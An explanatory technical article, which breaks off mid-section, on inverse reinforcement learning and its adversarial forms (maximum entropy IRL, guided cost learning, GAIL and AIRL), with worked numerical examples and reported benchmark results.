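# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and its meta-learned variants

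## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why the answer is not unique

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is a machine-learning method that infers an agent's objective from recordings of it performing a task. The agent may be a person driving a car, a simulated robot or another program. AIRL expresses the objective as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation and can then be used to train a second agent. Meta-learned variants of AIRL train on many related tasks, so that they can infer the objective of a new task in the same family from a few recordings, sometimes only one.

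Throughout the history of these methods, researchers have asked whether training converges and whether it recovers the expert's reward. The second question is older than AIRL and arises from the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour, whichever algorithm is used.

### The decision problem and its inverse

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent acting step by step in a world that may respond at random. An MDP has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s,a), and dynamics T(s'|s,a), which give the probability of reaching state s' after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten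 steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as an immediate one. The return is the discounted sum Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t), and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

It helps to have a single object that describes where a policy spends its time. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, defines the discounted state-action occupancy (here with γ for the discount) as

d_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

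The factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies sum to one. The expected return is then the sum of d_π(s,a) r(s,a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. A policy therefore affects the expected return only through its occupancy, so two policies with the same occupancy have the same expected return under every reward function r(s,a).

Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a known reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as Ng and Russell (2000) posed it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The data are demonstrations, each a recorded sequence of an expert's states and actions, without the rewards.

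An inferred reward can still guide choices when the environment changes, whereas a policy fitted directly to the expert's state-action pairs describes only what the expert did in the original environment. If a road closes, for example, a table of a driver's habitual turns is of little use at the barrier, but a reward that weighs travel time against comfort still ranks the remaining routes. Economists have long made the same argument about government policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, where the very high tax on new cars had varied too little for anyone to predict the effect of a cut from past behaviour alone. Researchers instead estimated car owners' preferences and simulated their choices under other tax rates. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where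 a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Non-uniqueness is not always a problem. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. That is enough for anyone who only wants the same task done in the same environment. Which reward is recovered matters when someone wants to reuse it elsewhere or read it as a description of what the expert wants.

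### Many policies, many rewards

The first ambiguity also follows from the reasoning behind Abbeel and Ng's result. Suppose the reward is linear in features of the state and action, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), where φ might list motorway miles or left turns and θ holds the unknown weights. The expected return is then θ times the expected discounted feature totals, so a learner that matches the expert's totals also matches the expert's return, whatever θ is. But many policies have the same totals. For example, a commuter who averages ten motorway miles a day may drive ten every day, or twenty on alternate days.

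The second ambiguity concerns the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so it fits any demonstration. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and proposed heuristics that choose, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. However, the data give no evidence that the expert's reward had this property. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of difference between candidate rewards. Some, such as a change of scale, never alter the optimal policy and are harmless. Others do alter it, perhaps only in states that the expert never visited, where the demonstrations provide no information.

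### The shaping theorem

One family of harmless changes to the reward can be described exactly, and the description comes from a practical problem in ordinary reinforcement learning. Designers often add small extra rewards to guide a learner, and these can backfire. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle agent that receives −1 for every step and +100 at the goal. If each step in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gives a net reward of +2 and a step back gives −1. Riding forward and back then earns 1 per round indefinitely, so the agent has no incentive to reach the goal. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist, rewarded for driving towards the goal and not punished for driving away, rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

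Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward of each transition the term

F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This change to the reward, called potential-based shaping, leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. A converse also holds: without further assumptions about the MDP, any other transformation except positive linear rescaling may lead to suboptimal policies.

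A loop between two states shows the mechanism. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. The step from A to B earns a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The step back earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is discounted to −9 because it comes one step later, so the total is 0. The intermediate potentials cancel in the same way along any path, and over an infinite horizon with bounded potentials the discounted bonuses sum to −Φ of the starting state. An agent that starts in B receives a total bonus of −10 whatever it does, so the bonuses cannot influence its choices.

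The proof starts from Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. By Bellman's equation, Q(s,a) equals the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the best action in the next state s'. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s') inside the expectation, gives Bellman's equation for the shaped reward, with Q(s,a) − Φ(s) as its solution. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, the ranking of the actions does not change.

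A designer can use this freedom to shape a reward, but it makes inferring a reward from behaviour harder, because each potential function gives another reward that fits the demonstrations equally well.

All these rewards lead to the same behaviour only while the dynamics stay fixed. A reward r(s,a) does not take the next state as an input, so a shaping term inside it must be an average over next states, γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), which depends on the dynamics. In the two-state example, suppose that the action "go" leads from A to B and that the learned reward contains a shaping bonus of 9 for "go" in A. If a wall is then built between A and B, "go" leaves the agent in A and the correct shaping term becomes 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, but the learned reward still gives 9 for each attempt. A new agent trained on it can get a discounted return of 90 by pushing against the wall forever. The ambiguity is therefore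 a hazard in reward transfer, the practice of freezing a learned reward and training a new policy on it, often under changed dynamics.

### Maximum causal entropy

The first ambiguity, about policies, has a widely used answer. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the principle of maximum entropy: among all distributions over paths that match the expert's feature totals, choose the one with the highest entropy, that is, the one least committed to anything the data do not require. For deterministic dynamics the result is

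P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible paths. Paths with equal reward get equal probability, and better paths are exponentially more likely. An expert who sometimes errs is no embarrassment to such a model, because every path keeps some probability.

They tested the model on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxis, which covered more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks on a road network with over 300,000 states. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared on average 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's. A fastest-route model reached 72.4 per cent, and an earlier method that looks for a reward under which the demonstrated route scores higher than the alternatives by a margin reached 75.3 per cent. The gains are modest, but the models were compared on 7,403 trips they had not been trained on.

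The 2008 method handled random dynamics with an approximation that assumed chance had little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show that when the effect is large, the modelled agent takes risks that a sensible one would avoid. This happens because the entropy of a whole path includes the environment's randomness as well as the agent's, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. To avoid this, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, counted only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what it knows when it makes them. With discounting, this causal entropy is the expected value of −Σ γ^t log π(a_t|s_t).

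Maximising it subject to the feature-matching constraint is a standard constrained optimisation. Each constraint brings a multiplier, and the multipliers turn out to play the part of the reward weights θ. The solution has three parts:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The first two lines form the soft Bellman equation, which is the ordinary Bellman equation with the maximum over actions replaced by the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The third line is the softmax policy, which gives better actions higher probability but gives every action some probability. An agent that maximises its return plus an entropy bonus at every step follows this policy. Kang proves that, for γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the soft Bellman equation has exactly one bounded solution, so each reward leads to one policy.

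If a state has two actions with Q-values 1 and 0, their exponentials are 2.718 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The value of the state is log 3.718 = 1.313, which is the sum of the average Q-value, 0.731, and the entropy, 0.582. This is more than the 1 available from always taking the better action, because the objective also rewards randomness. The soft advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), is −0.313 for the first action and −1.313 for the second. By the third line above, it equals log π(a|s).

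That identity limits what behaviour can reveal. Adding 5 to both Q-values raises the state's value to 6.313 but leaves the advantages and probabilities unchanged. A shaping term has the same effect, since it moves every Q-value in a state by the same amount. Maximum entropy therefore selects one policy among the many that match the data, but it does not resolve the shaping ambiguity in the reward. It does remove some other ambiguities. An agent with zero reward everywhere would only maximise its entropy, so purposeful behaviour rules that reward out. Once the weight on entropy is fixed, behaviour also reveals the reward's scale. For example, if the two Q-values above are one-off rewards, doubling them changes the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12.

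### Fitting the reward, and what it costs

To fit a reward r_θ, one adjusts θ until the demonstrations are as probable as possible under the softmax policy. The log-likelihood reduces to the expert's expected return under r_θ minus the soft value of the starting state, plus a constant. Its gradient is

E_expert[Σ γ^t ∇r_θ(s_t,a_t)] − E_model[Σ γ^t ∇r_θ(s_t,a_t)].

The update raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where the current model goes, and it stops when their visit frequencies match. Suppose an expert in the two-action state takes the first action 90 per cent of the time, the current model takes it 73 per cent of the time, and each action's one-off reward is a separate free parameter. The gradient is 0.90 − 0.73 = 0.17 for the first reward and −0.17 for the second. The fit ends when the gap between the rewards reaches log 9, about 2.2. The model's behaviour depends only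 on this gap, so rewards of 12.2 and 10 fit as well as 2.2 and 0.

Gleave and Toyer note that the likelihood view allows any differentiable reward, including a neural network, though the original justification by feature matching then no longer applies.

The second expectation is hard to compute. In the deterministic case it comes from the normalising constant Z, a sum over every possible path, and ten actions over twenty steps give 10^20 action sequences. Both of Ziebart's papers avoid this enumeration by working backwards from the last step, one state at a time. This method requires known dynamics and a manageable number of states, and the computation must be repeated whenever θ changes. A robot arm described by ten coordinates, each divided into twenty values, has about 10^13 states. Because of this obstacle, researchers began to estimate the constant from samples, and later to train a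 classifier, the discriminator, in its place.

Econometricians know the same model as dynamic discrete choice. In 1987 John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices to sequences of choices. In each period, Rust's agents see a private shock to the payoff of every action and take the best action, so their choices look random only to an observer who cannot see the shocks. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, the choice probabilities are the softmax. Kang proves that if these shocks have mean zero and unit scale, and the entropy weight is 1, the same reward gives the same Q-values, policy and distribution of data in both models, so no record of states and actions could distinguish them. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' reading because they find it unclear why a person should care about the entropy of a decision rule. Both fields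 face the shaping ambiguity, which economists usually resolve by fixing the reward of one action in each state in advance.

### From one task to many

The methods so far treat each task as a new problem, so they don't use what similar tasks have in common. The taxi model was a partial exception, since it learned one set of road preferences from trips to many destinations. Meta-learning also lets the reward vary. It assumes a distribution of tasks, such as driving with different degrees of caution, each with its own reward and demonstrations. During meta-training, the system draws tasks from this distribution, adapts to each from a little data, and adjusts what the tasks share so that the next adaptation goes better. The shared part may be a set of starting weights, or a network that infers the intended task from a demonstration. The system is then tested on a held-out task from the same distribution,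 with only a few demonstrations to adapt to. Using several tasks can also narrow the choice of reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites two earlier studies in which combining behaviour from multiple tasks reduced the ambiguity. This depends on the tasks sharing part of the reward, because each task with an entirely separate reward adds its own unknown potential.

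## Reward learning recast as a contest with a classifier, 2016

Maximum entropy IRL was hard to use on large problems because of its normalising constant, Z. Researchers had already estimated Z from sampled paths, and in 2016 they improved the estimate by training a policy to supply the samples. That year, researchers also began to imitate experts by training a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. By the end of the year, they had shown that the two methods are the same algorithm with the right classifier.

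### Estimating the constant from samples

Write τ for a path and r_θ(τ) for its total reward under the current guess. Draw M paths from a distribution q whose probabilities are known. Then

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(r_θ(τ_j)) / q(τ_j).

Dividing by q, a technique called importance sampling, corrects for q producing some paths more often than others. The estimate is correct on average for any q that can produce every path, but a bad q makes it very unreliable. Suppose only three paths exist and their exponentiated rewards are 6, 3 and 1, so that Z = 10. If q draws them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, every draw gives exactly 10. If the probabilities are instead 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90, single draws give 600, 33 or 1.1. In 37 per cent of batches of 100 draws, the best path is never drawn and the estimate is near 4.

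The best q is therefore proportional to exp(r_θ), which is the maximum entropy distribution for the current reward. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus moves a policy towards that distribution, so the policy can serve as the sampler. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) used this idea in *Guided Cost Learning* (a cost is a reward with its sign reversed). Earlier sampling methods kept q fixed, either uniform or close to the demonstrations. Guided cost learning runs the current policy, adds the new paths to all the earlier ones, updates the reward network, improves the policy slightly under the new reward, and repeats. It doesn't need to find the optimal policy for any intermediate reward, which was the computationally demanding part of the older methods.

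The demonstrations also had to go into the pool of sampled paths. Without them the objective often became unbounded, because training could keep raising the reward of demonstrated paths that no sample covered without raising the estimate of Z to match.

The tests included two tasks on a real two-armed robot, each with 25 to 30 demonstrations that people gave by moving the arm by hand. In placing a dish in a rack, guided cost learning succeeded every time and an earlier method with non-adaptive samples never did. In pouring almonds into a cup, guided cost learning succeeded 84.7 per cent of the time and the earlier method 10 per cent. The 84.7 per cent came from a policy trained for the new cup position while the reward was still being updated. When the researchers froze the learned reward and trained a new policy on it, success fell to 34 per cent on the pouring task but was still 100 per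 cent on the dish task. They concluded that on complex tasks the learned reward tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the policy and discard the reward. This is reasonable if the goal is only to perform the task, but it leaves the expert's objective unknown.

### The best classifier and its log-odds

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, were working on a different problem, the generation of realistic data such as images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, and the discriminator D outputs the probability that a sample is real. In imitation, the expert's behaviour takes the place of the real data and the learner's policy takes the place of the generator. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise

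E_expert[log D(x)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(x))]

and adjusts the policy to lower it. Here x may be a whole path or a single state-action pair.

Hold the policy fixed, and let p_E(x) and p_π(x) be the probabilities of x under the expert and the policy. The contribution of x to the objective is p_E log D + p_π log(1 − D). Its derivative with respect to D is p_E/D − p_π/(1 − D), which is zero at

D*(x) = p_E(x) / (p_E(x) + p_π(x)).

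The odds D*/(1 − D*) are then p_E/p_π, and so

log D*(x) − log(1 − D*(x)) = log p_E(x) − log p_π(x).

A classifier trained only on labelled examples thus estimates the ratio of two densities without needing a formula for either. If an action makes up 6 per cent of the expert's behaviour and 2 per cent of the learner's, the best classifier outputs 0.75 for it, and the log-odds are log 3, or about 1.1.

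Substituting D* into the objective gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's distribution and the expert's. This divergence measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are equal. The policy therefore does best by reproducing the expert's distribution, and at that point D* is 1/2 everywhere.

Goodfellow and colleagues prove that training converges if the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round and each update changes the generator's distribution directly, by a small enough amount. In practice, training adjusts network weights instead, and in their experiments they trained the discriminator for one step per round. They also warn that a generator trained too far ahead of its discriminator can end up producing only a few different outputs. Adversarial imitation has the same gap between proof and practice, and later researchers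 proposed many remedies.

### Guided cost learning as a GAN

A GAN's generator usually has no density that anyone can evaluate. A policy does give the probability of each action, and Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, put that known quantity inside the discriminator:

D(τ) = exp f(τ) / (exp f(τ) + π(τ)), with f(τ) = r_θ(τ) − log Z.

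Here π(τ) is the learner's probability of producing the path, and log Z is now a trainable parameter. The discriminator's log-odds are f(τ) − log π(τ), and the best possible log-odds are log p_E(τ) − log π(τ). Setting the two equal gives f(τ) = log p_E(τ). This does not depend on π, so the optimal f stays the same while the policy changes. Finn, Christiano and colleagues suggest that this may make training more stable, but the paper is purely theoretical.

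Gradient ascent on the discriminator's objective moves θ in the direction

E_expert[(1 − D)∇r_θ] − E_policy[D∇r_θ],

which can be rearranged as

E_expert[∇r_θ] − Σ_τ (p_E(τ) + π(τ)) D(τ) ∇r_θ(τ).

The first term is the expert part of the maximum entropy gradient. In the second term, D(τ) = exp f(τ) / (exp f(τ) + π(τ)), so once exp f is close to p_E, the weight on each path is close to exp f(τ), the probability that the reward model assigns to that path. The sum is then the model part of the gradient. Training log Z to its optimum makes these weights add up to one, so training the discriminator performs maximum entropy IRL. The resulting Z is the importance-sampling estimate from guided cost learning, with the current model used in place of the expert's unknown density.

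The policy's side is simpler. If its training signal is the discriminator's log-odds, its objective is

E_policy[r_θ(τ) − log π(τ)] − log Z,

which is expected reward plus entropy, less a constant. Guided cost learning uses the same objective to improve its sampler.

All this seems to require the dynamics, since the probability of a path includes the probability of every transition in it:

π(τ) = ρ(s_0) Π_t π(a_t|s_t) T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t),

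where ρ is the distribution of starting states. But the model's probability of the same path contains the same factors ρ and T, multiplied by exp(Σ r_θ(s_t,a_t))/Z. The discriminator depends only on the ratio of the two, and there the shared factors cancel:

p_θ(τ)/π(τ) = exp(Σ_t r_θ(s_t,a_t)) / (Z Π_t π(a_t|s_t)).

If a two-step path has total reward 1, log Z is 2, and the learner gave the actions probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, then D = 0.368/(0.368 + 0.2) = 0.65. If the environment had a one in ten chance of producing those transitions, both 0.368 and 0.2 would shrink tenfold and D would still be 0.65. The learner therefore needs no model of the environment, but it must be able to act in the environment or a simulator.

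The cancellation still holds when the dynamics are random, but the interpretation of f changes. At the optimum, exp f(τ) is the product of the expert's action probabilities. When every action has only one possible outcome and the starting state is fixed, f(τ) is the total reward minus a constant. When outcomes are random, f(τ) also differs from the total reward by how much better or worse than expected each next state turned out to be.

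Since the policy's density is known, one could fit the policy to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, without a discriminator. Finn, Christiano and colleagues argue that this goes wrong when the policy is too simple to represent everything the expert does. Suppose an expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and the policy can produce only a single bell curve of steering angles. Maximum likelihood centres the curve between the two, so the policy steers into the obstacle. Adversarial training favours a policy that picks one side, which loses variety but produces behaviour the expert might have shown.

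### Copying the policy and skipping the reward

Five months earlier, Ho and Ermon (2016) had arrived at a discriminator through different reasoning in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL). They asked why anyone who only wants to imitate the expert should first learn a reward, since learning one takes a lot of computation and the reward doesn't directly specify how to act.

Ho and Ermon first showed that running maximum causal entropy IRL with an unrestricted reward, then running reinforcement learning on the learned reward, produces the policy whose discounted state-action occupancy equals the expert's. IRL can therefore be seen as a matching problem with one constraint per state-action pair, where the rewards are the Lagrange multipliers on those constraints. Each occupancy belongs to exactly one policy, so matching the expert's occupancy reproduces the expert's policy.

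Exact matching is useless with limited data, however. In a large environment most state-action pairs appear in no demonstration, and the learner would have to avoid them all. Ho and Ermon therefore penalise the difference between occupancies instead of forbidding it. They prove that each way of penalising the reward function in IRL corresponds to a way of measuring that difference. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of fixed features gives the older feature-matching methods, which scale well but can't copy an expert whose aims the features leave out. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a discriminator can estimate. The problem becomes

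min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π),

where H is the causal entropy and λ its weight. (Their own formulas exchange D and 1 − D, because they give the learner's data the label 1.) The solution is a saddle point, at which neither the policy nor the discriminator can do better by changing alone.

In each round, GAIL runs the current policy to collect state-action pairs and takes one gradient step on the discriminator. It then improves the policy with −log(1 − D(s,a)) as the reward, using trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

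Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. They used TRPO to train the expert policies on the true reward, and each demonstration was a stretch of about 50 state-action pairs. They mainly compared GAIL with behavioural cloning, which fits the expert's actions by supervised learning. Cloning tends to need a lot of data, because a small error takes the learner into states that the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger errors.

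| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
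| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

With four demonstrations, about 200 state-action pairs, GAIL matched the expert on Hopper and HalfCheetah, where behavioral cloning had learned almost nothing. But on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target, GAIL with four demonstrations scored below a random policy, which got −43.2. A small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score only to −32.4.

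GAIL reduced only the amount of expert data needed. It still trained on 25 million state-action pairs from the environment for each of Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant (500 iterations of 50,000), and on 75 million for Humanoid. Ho and Ermon say this was comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true reward. The table is weak evidence that training converges reliably, because outside Reacher each score comes from a single trained policy, run 50 times.

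### Why neither discriminator gave a usable reward

When GAIL succeeds completely, the two occupancies are equal and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair. The log-odds are then 0 everywhere, and GAIL's own reward, −log(1 − D), is log 2 everywhere. A constant reward gives a new agent no reason to prefer reaching the goal to missing it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward.

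Stopping before the optimum does not help much, because the log-odds then compare the expert with the learner's current behaviour. An action that makes up 6 per cent of the expert's behaviour has log-odds of 1.1 when the learner takes it 2 per cent of the time, but −0.7 if the learner overshoots to 12 per cent, although the expert's preferences have not changed. Rawat and Rust add that occupancies depend on the dynamics, so a reward taken from the discriminator also depends on the training environment and can fail in a new one. These problems do not count against GAIL as an imitation method, since its purpose was to bypass the reward. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) observes that Ho and Ermon accordingly do not analyse the reward their discriminator learns.

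The discriminator of Finn, Christiano and colleagues also outputs 0.5 at its optimum, but it computes that output by comparing exp f(τ) with a known density, π(τ). An output of 0.5 means the two are equal. Since π(τ) by then equals the expert's density, f still holds information about the expert even though the discriminator can no longer tell the policy's trajectories from the expert's.

The method's weakness is that it evaluates whole paths. Fu, Luo and Levine, who named it GAN-GCL and were the first to test it, found it ineffective on all but the simplest of their benchmark tasks. They attribute this to the high variance of estimates made from entire paths. For example, if the expert goes left 60 per cent of the time at every step and the learner 50 per cent, the density ratio for one step is 1.2 or 0.8. The ratio for a path is the product of its step ratios, and under the learner's sampling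 the variance of that product is about 50 after 100 steps and over 300 million after 500. Kang states the general rule that the variance of such path weights grows exponentially with the horizon.

Mixing demonstrations into the samples caps the weights, but the paths still become too easy to tell apart. After 500 steps in this example, the best log-odds are typically around 10 for an expert's path and −10 for a learner's. D is then so close to 1 or 0 that most paths contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and a few unusual ones determine the update.

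Classifying whole paths also makes poor use of the demonstrations. Fifty demonstrations give a path-level discriminator only fifty positive examples, whereas GAIL's discriminator gets one from every time step. Fu, Luo and Levine report that the path-level version easily overfits and gives the policy a poor learning signal. AIRL, which they proposed in the same paper, applies the discriminator to single steps, as GAIL does, and keeps the policy's known probability in the discriminator's formula.

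## AIRL, a discriminator that contains a reward, 2017-2018

To develop AIRL, Fu and colleagues began with a single-step classifier that works well for imitation. They then restricted the form of its trainable function so that one part could serve as a reward for a new agent after the environment changes.

### Classifying one step at a time

For a state s and an action a, the simplest AIRL discriminator is

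D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

Here f is a trainable function, usually a neural network, and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. Training the discriminator changes only f. Since 1 − D = π(a|s) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)), dividing D by 1 − D cancels the denominators and leaves exp f(s,a) / π(a|s). Taking logarithms,

log D(s,a) − log(1 − D(s,a)) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

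AIRL uses this quantity as the policy's reward, so the policy maximises a learned reward, here f, plus an entropy bonus, as with the path-level classifier. Gleave and Toyer point out that this reward is the sum of two signals already common in adversarial training, log D and −log(1 − D). GAIL uses only −log(1 − D), which is always positive, whereas the sum can be positive or negative.

AIRL classifies single steps instead of whole paths, which needs some justification. The log-odds of a path are the sum of r − log π over its steps, minus log Z. AIRL builds its classifier from one term of this sum, and f absorbs the constant. Kang stresses that deriving a single-step classifier from the path classifier would give a different result, because the same step can occur at many times and after many histories. The case for AIRL's substitute is that it gives the policy and the discriminator roughly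 the right updates. The policy's update is the one above. The discriminator's gradient is that of the path-level classifier, with single steps in place of paths and f in place of the path's reward. When D is near 1/2, this gradient is half of E_expert[∇f] − E_policy[∇f], which has the form of the maximum entropy gradient.

Gleave and Toyer prove that the match is exact if the dynamics are deterministic, there is no discounting, and f and π are already the soft advantage and the soft-optimal policy of some reward. They add that f is not guaranteed to be a soft advantage at any point during training. Their theorem helps explain why AIRL often works, but it does not prove that training converges.

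### What f holds at the end of training

Suppose in some state the expert goes left 80 per cent of the time and right 20 per cent. The learner still chooses each direction half the time, and the expert and learner reach this state equally often. The best classifier gives "left" a value of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615, and the policy's reward for going left is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. The table covers both actions from this point until the learner matches the expert.

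| Action and stage | Learner's probability | Best D | Policy's reward | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, early | 0.5 | 0.615 | 0.47 | −0.22 |
| Right, early | 0.5 | 0.286 | −0.92 | −1.61 |
| Left, converged | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Right, converged | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.61 |

The policy's reward pushes the learner towards the left and fades to zero as the learner approaches the expert's behaviour. GAIL's log-odds fade in the same way. In AIRL, however, f stays at log 0.8 = −0.22 for left and log 0.2 = −1.61 for right.

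When the policy equals the expert's policy π_E, the best classifier outputs 1/2 everywhere. This requires exp f(s,a) = π_E(a|s), so f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s). If the expert is soft-optimal for its reward, log π_E(a|s) is the soft advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s).

The assumption that both agents reach the state equally often matters before convergence. A single-step classifier compares how often each agent is in state s and takes action a, which depends on the agent's earlier actions. If the expert reached this state three times as often as the learner, the best f for going left would be log(3 × 0.8) = 0.88 instead of −0.22. The function would then reflect both the expert's preferences and the learner's current behavior. The best f for whole paths does not depend on the learner this way, so AIRL gives up that independence in exchange for easier training. The dependence disappears only when the learner's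 state frequencies also match the expert's.

Kang also observes that f at convergence contains no information beyond the expert's action probabilities, which econometricians estimate directly from records of choices. On this view, the discriminator's hard task is to split the advantage into the part due to the immediate reward and the part due to what the action leads to.

### Why an advantage is a poor reward to reuse

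An agent that maximises the soft advantage in the training environment behaves exactly like the expert, so the advantage is a valid reward there. But Fu and colleagues call it heavily "entangled", because it scores each action by what the optimal policy would do in that environment.

The entanglement is so strong that an agent maximising the reward log π_E(a|s) plus entropy will reproduce the expert's old policy in any environment. This follows from the soft Bellman equation. If every state has a soft value of 0, then Q(s,a) = log π_E(a|s), and the value of each state is log Σ_a π_E(a|s) = log 1 = 0, as assumed. This is the equation's only bounded solution, and it doesn't depend on the dynamics. In the example, the new agent will still try to go left 80 per cent of the time even if someone bricks up the left passage.

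Retraining on such a reward gains nothing over keeping the old policy, which defeats the purpose of inferring a reward.

### Separating reward from value

To repair this, Fu and colleagues let f depend on the next state s' and give it a fixed structure:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

They intend g as the reward to keep and h as a shaping potential to discard after training. The discriminator is the same except that f(s,a,s') replaces f(s,a). In their general version, g can also take the action as input, but their theoretical results require g to depend only on the state.

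The structure copies the soft advantage. When the true reward r(s) depends only on the state and each action has a single outcome s', the soft Q-value is r(s) + γV(s'), and the advantage is

r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

Setting g = r and h = V reproduces the advantage exactly. Gleave and Toyer note that a state-only g could not do this on its own, because the advantage differs between actions in the same state and g(s) does not. The potential h supplies the difference because it is also evaluated at the next state, which depends on the action.

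In the example, suppose going left leads to state x and going right leads to state y, with γ = 0.9. The two values of f differ by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Because g(s) and h(s) are the same for both actions, the difference must come from 0.9 × (h(x) − h(y)), so h(x) exceeds h(y) by 1.54. h therefore captures the preference for going left as a higher value for state x. g contains no bonus for going left, so if the left passage later closes, a new agent trained on g can still learn which route leads to rewarding states.

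Adding h does not achieve this if g can see the action. Kang shows that for any potential h at all, one can choose

g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − γh(s') + h(s)

and obtain the same f. The discriminator cannot tell these choices apart, and one of them, with h = 0, puts the entire advantage back into g. The state-only restriction therefore does most of the work.

The structure fits less well when outcomes are random. In that case, Fu and colleagues treat f(s,a,s') as an estimate of the advantage from one sampled next state. Suppose two actions can lead to the same state with different probabilities, and the expert prefers one of them. The advantage differs between the actions, but f is the same for both whenever they lead to that state. Gleave and Toyer point out that no function of s and s' alone can match the advantage here.

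### Disentangled rewards and the decomposability condition

To make the aim precise, Fu and colleagues called a reward r'(s,a,s') *disentangled* with respect to the true reward r and a set of dynamics if r' and r have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. Because the definition compares only optimal policies, a disentangled reward can have different values from the true one. The definition also depends on the set of dynamics, so a reward that is safe to reuse after one kind of change might be unsafe after another.

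Theorem 5.1 of the AIRL paper gives a sufficient condition for a reward to be disentangled. Suppose the true reward depends only on the state and the training dynamics satisfy the decomposability condition, defined below. If an IRL method finds a state-only reward r'(s) that produces the optimal policy in training, then r' is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

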